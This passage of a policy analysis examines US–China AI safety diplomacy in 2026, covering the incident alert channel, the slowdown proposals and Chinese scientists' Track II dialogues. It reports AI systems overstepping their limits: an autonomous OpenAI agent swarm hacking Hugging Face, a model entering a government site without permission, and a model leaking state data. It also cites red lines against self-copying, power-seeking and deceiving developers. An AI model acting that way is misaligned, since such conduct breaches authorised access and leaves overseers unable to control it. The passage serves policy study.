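China probably gave up very little by making the promise. Party leaders insist on tight personal control of the nuclear forces, so they would have strong reasons not to let a machine decide whether to launch even if no other country had asked. China also has a long-standing policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so it has had less need than other powers for a system that can launch within minutes. The promise may be starting to limit China more, because the Pentagon believes China is working towards the ability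 to launch as soon as it detects an attack, and automation is more useful to a state that wants to react that fast.

Nobody can verify the promise, because neither government can inspect the other's command software and the statement doesn't provide for inspections. A government that intended to break the promise could have made it just as easily. The reason for the delay is unclear. Chinese officials may have had real doubts about the wording, or they may have held back a concession that was easy to make because the Americans wanted it.

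The statement has some value as a precedent because Xi made a commitment about AI and China's most sensitive weapons directly with an American president, without waiting for the United Nations.

China seems to have been more cautious at the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of bringing AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China appears to have abstained. An abstention would be weak evidence either way, because states with nuclear weapons tend to resist resolutions from other states on how to manage their arsenals. But it would suggest that China was not eager to expand the Lima sentence into a broader statement.

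### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Shortly before the visit, the American company Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

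In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society thinks Mythos was part of the reason AI safety rose up the agenda. According to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful tools for cyberattacks, keep them from Chinese users, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support an agreement on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

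This is some of the better evidence that China wants contact for its own reasons, but it bears more on attacks by people than on a system that nobody controls. A government afraid of American hackers would want a telephone line to Washington, but it might also want more powerful models of its own. Lee expects Beijing to promote AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) while regulating them.

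US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to the Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also said the administration would put American best practices and values into the safeguards and "then roll those out to the world". These remarks gave China a reason to be wary, because a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington saw the talks as a way for the country ahead in AI to write the rules. The two presidents discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing but did not formally set one up, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

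### New York, 20 September 2026

The next few months were not promising. On 7 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about rumours of AI talks. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to Shao and Feng's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026). On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, Lim and Kok report. Meanwhile, American AI executives were arguing in public about a slowdown and whether China could be trusted to join one. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared risks.

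The talks took place four days later at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of economic policy, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a means of communication, not anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chip-making tools, an issue China has long wanted to reopen.

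The Chinese side did not respond publicly to the proposal. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and that AI had come up. The official summary, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention alerts.

Four days later China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description implies that Geneva belonged to a different process. Including AI in the trade talks has an advantage for a halt, because He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and can reach Xi far more easily than the diplomat who led the Geneva delegation could. A serious drawback is that a trade dispute could also interrupt talks about alerts if they depend on the same officials and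 calendar as talks about tariffs. In addition, neither He nor Bessent runs an agency that tests AI models.

### Washington, September 2026

China agreed within a week, whereas the nuclear statement had taken about a year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after Xi's three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. The presidents had discussed an AI dialogue in May, so officials may have begun preparing over the summer, but the speed still suggests that Beijing can decide quickly on a modest request when Xi has a summit to attend.

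ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts from the White House and the Chinese State Council, which match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council said "in November 2026".

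They also use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which the administration uses for AI in general, not only for systems that exceed human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the State Council's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows that an American announcement of what China has agreed to can go further than China's own.

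Trump has often dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add safeguards that might weaken America's lead.

An interview with Bessent published on 3 October, a week after the summit, raises doubts about how much the two governments had settled. According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thinks Beijing would agree to it. He may have recorded the interview before the summit, or he may have meant the detailed procedure rather than the channel itself. If he meant the procedure, the presidents had agreed to have a channel but not on what either side would use it for.

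The same interview contains the most direct evidence that the two governments have discussed loss of control. Bessent told Brown that the talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists and other groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent believed the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open-weight models were. He said an incident in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change their minds.

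If this account is accurate, Chinese leaders have begun to see their own models as a danger to China, and that self-interested fear might lead them to accept a halt. But the account comes from one side, and Bessent had reason to present the talks as a success and Chinese models as the problem. Brown points out that Beijing also fears that AI could weaken the Party's control over information. A model that leaks state data would worry Chinese officials for both reasons.

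On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted to continue the dialogue but that the United Nations should remain the main channel. Guo described the dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The mention of reciprocity suggests that in an emergency Chinese leaders would expect American laboratories to stop on the same terms as theirs.

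The two militaries have held separate talks. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that officers from both countries held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry said they had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but it did not mention AI. A complete halt would have to include military computers, which are closer to these officers' work than to that of the trade officials who met in New York.

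### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

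Bessent described the agreement inconsistently. In one sentence, he said the presidents agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not act alone in "major military actions". Later, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might cover only the start of a campaign, and Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "human control", since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision without really controlling it.

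The Chinese summary of the meeting contains no such agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi has said similar things in many other places. His statement is compatible with Bessent's account, because a government that wants all AI under human control presumably wants this for military AI too. But it is a general principle about AI, not a bilateral promise about weapons. According to the summary, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The summary attributes nothing to him about military AI.

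Chinese summaries are short and often leave things out. But China did publish the nuclear statement in 2024, when it had actually agreed to one, so the omission tells against Bessent's version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody who had heard only Bessent thought it 70% likely that Xi had agreed to what Bessent described. Suppose also that a Chinese summary would leave out a real agreement of this kind 40% of the time, and would always leave out one that did not exist. After reading the summary, that person should think the agreement

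(0.70 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 1) = 0.28 ÷ 0.58, or about 48% likely.

Xi may have said something general about human control that Bessent reported as agreement to the American wording, or the presidents may have agreed, but only in conversation. Either way, China has not publicly bound itself to anything new on military AI, and in February it declined to join the principles on the subject that other countries signed in Spain. Even a firm agreement would have done little to bring about a halt, because a rule that a person must approve an attack does not require any AI system to be shut down.

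Earlier on the day of the bilateral meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of SI or attempt to restrain it, and would not let that happen. He added that the technology was almost entirely good but had some bad elements, which people had to manage very carefully. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports the speech in Turkish. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) likewise reports that Trump acknowledged the risks but said Washington would resist measures that stifled development.

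Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both contrast the two presidents' positions in their headlines. The contrast makes Xi look like the more willing partner, but Trump's position makes Xi's call less informative about whether China would cooperate. As long as Washington rejects global rules, Beijing can ask for them with little risk of having to obey them.

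Trump was speaking about regulation rather than emergencies, and a president who opposes global rules could still ask for a halt if a system escaped. But the speech would make China harder to persuade. Chinese officials could ask why they should shut down their industry at the request of a government that had promised to stop anyone from restraining its own. They would also have another reason for suspicion, because the Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit.

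### What is public about the alert channel

Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In November he referred to "serious incidents", and the official texts from Washington say only "incidents". These wordings differ a good deal in practice. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most people would call this a serious AI incident, but whether it threatened China's national security is debatable. EconoTimes reported that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. One official might think that incident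 too small to report, while another might see a model entering a foreign government's computers without permission as the kind of early sign the channel is for.

The channel also seems to cover less than its name suggests. As EconoTimes describes Bessent's remarks, either government could use it to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. That covers an American company losing control of an American model, but not obviously a case in which American officials suspect that a Chinese model is out of control, while Chinese officials have either not noticed or kept quiet. The Americans could presumably still call, but nothing public sets out how China should treat an accusation.

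A government also has to learn about an incident before it can report it. In October, Bessent told Brown that the American government's reviews of new models were voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory ignored safety concerns. Lim and Kok observe that the proposed system does not include private companies. Even the fastest line to Beijing would be of little use if a company spent two days investigating before it told the government.

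Bessent expects the wider dialogue to include exchanges of good practice in testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list this topic. Such exchanges could help experts judge each other's warnings, as could the mutual recognition of safety tests in China's 2025 Action Plan.

Outside experts have suggested how to fill the gaps. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the two sides should name points of contact, agree on how to classify incidents, and set emergency communication procedures. Sun thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. In Sun's view, the two sides don't need to trust each other first, because the channel rests on weaknesses they share. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government might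 mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Manoj Harjani of the Singaporean school RSIS told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification system, and that the question was whether they would use it effectively. There is reason to doubt it, because calls on earlier hotlines between the two countries have sometimes gone unanswered.

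The channel does not appear to be working yet. Bessent gave no start date in remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), and neither president announced one in Shenzhen. No test message or exchange of contact details has become public.

There is also no public confirmation that the round of talks due in November took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, EconoTimes reports. The Straits Times had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. They may also have held a working meeting in private. But neither Bessent's account of the summit nor the Chinese summary describes a session of the dialogue. A short delay would matter little, and the next obvious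 occasion for the talks is the fourth Trump–Xi summit of the year, at the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Xiong says the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and they could include the channel in it.

### Why a duty to warn is less than a duty to stop

The two governments have agreed to set up a channel, but nothing in the published texts obliges either to warn the other of a serious incident. China could stay silent about one without breaking any promise it has made in public.

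A duty to warn would be a real advance. Governments, including China's, have accepted one for nuclear accidents, under a convention concluded after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A state must promptly tell others about any accident that could spread radiation across its borders, including the time, place and nature of the release. The convention does not require the state to shut down the reactor, or its neighbours to shut down theirs.

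An emergency halt would require something like that last step. If an American laboratory lost control of a model at midnight, American officials might send an alert by two o'clock, and a Chinese duty officer might acknowledge it by three. The channel would have worked perfectly, but copies of the model might still be running on rented computers in China, and every Chinese laboratory would still be training models. Chinese leaders would have yet to decide whether to believe the alert, whether Chinese systems had the same flaw, and whether to stop those systems, and the warning would not commit them to any of these decisions.

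Warnings and halts also differ in which government they burden. A warning mostly harms the state whose model has failed, through embarrassment and perhaps lost secrets, whereas a halt also requires the other state to switch off systems that seem to be working normally, on the word of a competitor. A government could therefore be sincere about exchanging warnings and still refuse to halt its own systems.

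A working channel would nevertheless improve the chances of a halt. If each side had used it to report small incidents honestly, officials would have some reason to believe a report of a large one. They would also know whom to call and what kind of evidence to send. Separately, the channel could keep one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack and retaliating.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for joining the two duties. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. In the same article, they agreed that the state whose weapon was involved would do everything it could to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. American and Chinese negotiators could write a similar clause for AI, requiring each government to shut down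 its own failing system and confirm to the other that it had done so. China would find it harder to prove the shutdown to the Americans than to carry it out.

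## How Beijing answered the 2026 calls for a slowdown

About two weeks before Trump and Xi agreed on the alert channel, the heads of leading American AI companies publicly called for slower AI development and said China would eventually have to take part. The Chinese foreign ministry replied within two days. This exchange is so far the closest to a direct test of how China would respond to a request for restraint. But the request was for a slowdown, not an emergency halt, and it came from company executives who could not commit the United States to anything.

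### What the companies proposed

The calls followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in a widely shared post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs.

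Altman then suggested a deal between the two presidents and said it should win them both the Nobel Peace Prize. He wanted the United States and China to agree on "some shared standards and testing" for AI, according to *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026). *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that he thought this would be easy and compared it to "a one-page document".

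On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a longer plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

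The plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and work out how to verify compliance.

China had no part until the third step, although Amodei said the steps did not have to happen strictly in order. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said they agreed with Amodei.

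Amodei's essay described China as both a necessary partner and a threat. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, Associated Press, 2026) quotes him as writing that global pacing "will require cooperation with China" and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

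### The official answer

On 14 September a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He added that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development for the good of everyone. The ministry's English transcript, which Forlini (2026) quotes in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, has slightly different wording but the same meaning.

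In the remarks these reports quote, Guo did not mention slowing or pausing AI. The term "fear-mongering" may have been aimed at fear of AI, fear of China, or both. Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Нагнетание страха лишь помешает эффективному глобальному управлению ИИ* (2026), describes the remarks as a comment on news stories that combined the call for a slowdown with Amodei's warning about China.

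Forlini writes that Trump and Xi had both rejected a slowdown. That is a stronger claim than Guo's words support, and Xi had said nothing in public about the proposal. Still, a government that wanted a slowdown could have criticised the chip restrictions and welcomed the rest of the proposal, and Guo did not do so.

China's commerce ministry may not have answered the slowdown proposal. Stan reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. But the ministry issued *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) on 9 September, three days before the essay, in response to American agencies' accusation the previous day that Chinese companies were copying American models. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary of the Chinese coverage, also connects the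 ministry's criticism with that accusation. The remark about hegemony was probably part of the same dispute.

That same week, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for China to move faster in setting up a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. Chen said AI directly threatened the Communist Party's control, according to the fuller text of Forlini's article. This suggests that Guo's answer did not reflect a general lack of concern about AI in Beijing. But Chen was calling for more government oversight, not for cooperation with the United States.

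### State media and commentators

Chinese state media were much harsher than the foreign ministry. The day before Guo spoke, Global Times, a nationalist state-run tabloid, published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". It said Amodei's true aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times often takes a harder line than Chinese diplomats, so its editorials are better evidence of which arguments the authorities allow than of what the government has decided.

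The editorial also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control" around the world, which could be an argument for cooperation. The newspaper was using the risk to oppose American restrictions, so this is weak evidence of real concern. But it does show that a state newspaper could attack Amodei without denying that AI might escape control.

*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a separate Global Times news report, gives reasons for distrust from three commentators, none of whom speaks for the government. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecommunications policy, found it contradictory to ask China to cooperate while trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once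 worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain influence and higher valuations by making their products seem dangerous, but warned that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

The distrust extended to people who build AI. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that the post spread widely and drew overwhelmingly supportive comments. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists used to believe that their American counterparts shared their hopes, and are now concluding that the Americans are driven by hostility to China. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot, and tend to miss how sincerely many Americans hold their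 beliefs about AI.

Many Chinese engineers now think OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger of AI for profit or to hold China back. In an emergency, this distrust could matter more than the foreign ministry's reply. If either company warned that it had lost control of a model, Chinese officials would probably ask Chinese engineers whether the warning was credible.

Liu Shengyu's post also suggests that engineers might accept a halt. Liu expected AI to surpass Liu's skills within a year and took no pleasure in it, but kept working because other companies would build the same models anyway. A halt that also stopped those companies would remove that reason to continue.

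### Would a slowdown preserve the American lead?

The main Chinese objection was that a slowdown would lock in an American lead that export controls already protect. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese companies are six months of work behind American ones. If both sides agree to work at half speed, the Chinese will need twelve months instead of six to reach the Americans' current level, so their lag in time will double. If only the Americans work at half speed, the Chinese will catch up after twelve months.

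The second possibility worries some Western critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Who benefits from a slowdown therefore depends largely on whether it binds both sides. If export controls stayed in place, American companies could also buy more advanced chips than Chinese companies could during the slowdown, and resume from a stronger position.

Amodei's own words support the Chinese objection. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Global Times quoted another passage, in which he predicted that measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". That prediction was about the restrictions, not the slowdown, but Chinese readers had little reason to separate the two.

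The American reply is that China is too dangerous a rival to be allowed to lead. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking, and to strengthen its armed forces. It said a shortage of compute was holding Chinese laboratories back. The Straits Times reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. On this reasoning, American companies can risk slowing down only if they are far enough ahead, so the export controls make a slowdown safer.

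This may be a good argument for American policy, but it gives Chinese leaders no reason to agree, because its premise is that China's success is the danger. Lizzi C. Lee raised this difficulty by asking Castillo and Chan what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help on safety while denying it advanced compute.

A different American argument might appeal more to Beijing. A 2025 article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that the closer a race for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes for both sides. A truce would help both get the technology at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. Unlike Amodei's proposal, which was designed to keep the United States ahead, such a deal would not require China to agree to stay behind.

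### No offer from the US government

Trump opposed the slowdown more plainly than Guo did. Forlini reports that on 14 September, the day of Guo's statement, Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" the country needed were a strong and smart president. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and told an audience by telephone that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress.

China therefore never had to decide whether to accept a slowdown. No American official had offered one, and agreeing to Amodei's plan would have meant promising restraint to a company whose own president had just rejected the idea. For the same reason, Guo's reply carried no risk. If Trump had proposed equal limits on both countries, a Chinese refusal would have been much stronger evidence.

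Trump's conduct shows how poorly such remarks can predict policy. Less than two weeks after rejecting guardrails, he agreed with Xi to set up the alert channel. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended steps similar to industry-wide outside evaluation, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). Trump dismissed guardrails and then accepted modest ones, so Guo's reply doesn't rule out a similar change in Beijing.

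The companies made new proposals on 30 November. Amodei called for American legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and said the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His proposal therefore kept the export controls, which Chinese commentators had objected to most. OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

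By 5 December, the press had apparently not reported any official Chinese answer to either proposal. Five days of silence is hardly evidence of anything, especially since both proposals were addressed mainly to American lawmakers and companies.

### Does refusing a slowdown predict refusing a halt?

Even the people who proposed the slowdown did not want a general halt. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Several explanations for China's answer in September are plausible, and its value as evidence about a halt depends on which is correct.

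If China's leaders refused mainly to avoid being held behind the United States, they would also have reason to refuse a halt that was long, open-ended or binding only on China, but much less reason to refuse a short one that stopped both sides. In the example with the six-month gap, a three-day halt would delay Chinese companies by three days. Chinese officials would still want a promise that American companies would not restart first.

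If Beijing refused because it did not believe American warnings about AI, it would also refuse in any emergency that only Americans could see. This would not apply to a system that was damaging Chinese networks, because Chinese experts could examine the damage themselves. The distrust that Irene Zhang describes makes disbelief a fairly likely explanation, at least for engineers and analysts.

China does not reject every American idea about AI safety. If it rejected any restraint that foreigners proposed, it would probably refuse a halt too, however clear the danger. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, comes closest to describing China this way. Chen told Forlini that China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate", and that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of power. But China accepted an American proposal for an alert channel the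 same month, and Chen also thought the two presidents might discuss a promise not to weaponise AI and principles to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing it.

Beijing's answer may also have depended on who proposed the slowdown and on what terms. The published Chinese replies were mostly about Amodei, and far less about Altman's one-page agreement. Amodei had told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Nobody knows how Beijing would have answered a proposal that came without new restrictions on China.

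*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose that a Chinese government willing to join an emergency halt would have answered Amodei as Guo did 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 95% of the time. Starting again from a 30% chance of cooperation, the new probability is

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905, or about 27%.

Someone who thinks a willing government would have answered this way only half the time should lower their estimate to about 18%. The higher figure seems more reasonable, because almost any Chinese government would have objected to a plan that included tighter export controls.

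Analysts of the September exchange mostly asked whether the two countries could reach an agreement, not whether they would stop AI together in a crisis. One pessimistic article, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, cites the delays before the summit as a reason for doubt. American officials had wanted a working group with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate, but had to raise AI in the trade talks instead. The two governments agreed on the alert channel within a week of that article, so distrust did not prevent all cooperation, though it could still block a larger request.

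Others thought an agreement might be possible. The Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* suggested that Trump's wish for the prize might lead to a deal with Xi. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has questioned the assumption that Xi is beyond reach and asked what would stop the heads of the AI companies from arranging a mutual pause. Two of the obstacles became clear in September. The executives couldn't speak for their own government, and the most detailed proposal called for new restrictions on China even though it needed China's help.

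Paul Triolo, who had found Xi's July speech groundbreaking, took a middle position. He told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models but that any agreement was a long way off. The two countries had not yet agreed on the role of government, or on which models to test and how. In an emergency, American and Chinese officials would therefore have no shared test of whether a model was out of control.

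## Chinese scientists and unofficial dialogues

Some of China's most senior scientists have said far more about losing control of AI than their government has. Several have discussed it in Track II dialogues, where experts and former officials from different countries talk without formally representing their governments. None of these scientists could order a halt, but Chinese leaders would probably ask some of them whether an American warning was credible, and their ideas may already have reached official texts.

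### How the talks work

Foundations and research institutes usually pay for Track II talks. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, have funded a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The participants are mostly academics, former diplomats and former defence officials, and they usually meet in third countries.

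R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in unofficial dialogues, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they let experts look for policies both governments might accept. The governments keep "total deniability" and can ignore whatever they dislike. Serving officials seldom have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours.

The results of these talks reach governments through published statements, private briefings and participants who also advise officials. Organisers often don't publicise the talks until they are over. Before another closed meeting between American and Chinese experts, in Thailand in May 2024, American participants asked DefenseScoop (2024) to hold its story until the talks had finished.

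Unofficial dialogues are possible because governments can disown them, but this also makes them weaker evidence that China would cooperate in a halt. A government can let its scholars discuss shutting down AI without committing to do it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together mainly computer scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit group, organises them with local partners.

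The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to IDAIS, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened it with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories recommended that governments define red lines for AI, require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, and cooperate to preserve the ability to do this. This is close to an emergency halt, but it covers only the system that crossed the line and its copies, not the rest of the industry.

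The scientists drew up a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* describes it as open to additions. Under the statement, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or build systems of similar ability, without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
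- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- mislead its makers about whether it might cross one of the other lines

Copying itself, seeking power or deceiving its makers would be signs that a system was escaping human control, so American and Chinese officials could use these lines as a shared test in an emergency. They would still have to agree on what counts as "unduly" increasing power. The line on self-improvement also lets a company use AI to speed up its research, as long as people approve and assist.

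On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the American research group FAR.AI, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name them or mention any promise from them. FAR.AI ran the Safe AI Forum at the time.

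In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed international agreements under which national AI safety authorities would meet and prepare for dangerous systems that might appear at any time, IT-Online reported. An international body would get states to adopt basic measures, such as registering models and setting tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response). *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, also calls for experts and authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Later, the body could set standards for verification, and states could close their markets to those that did not comply.

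These proposals would fill some of the gaps in the alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on two years later. But the Venice statement did not specify who could order a shutdown or how quickly it had to happen.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a statement. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. They then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

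| Chinese signatory | Post | Dialogues, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
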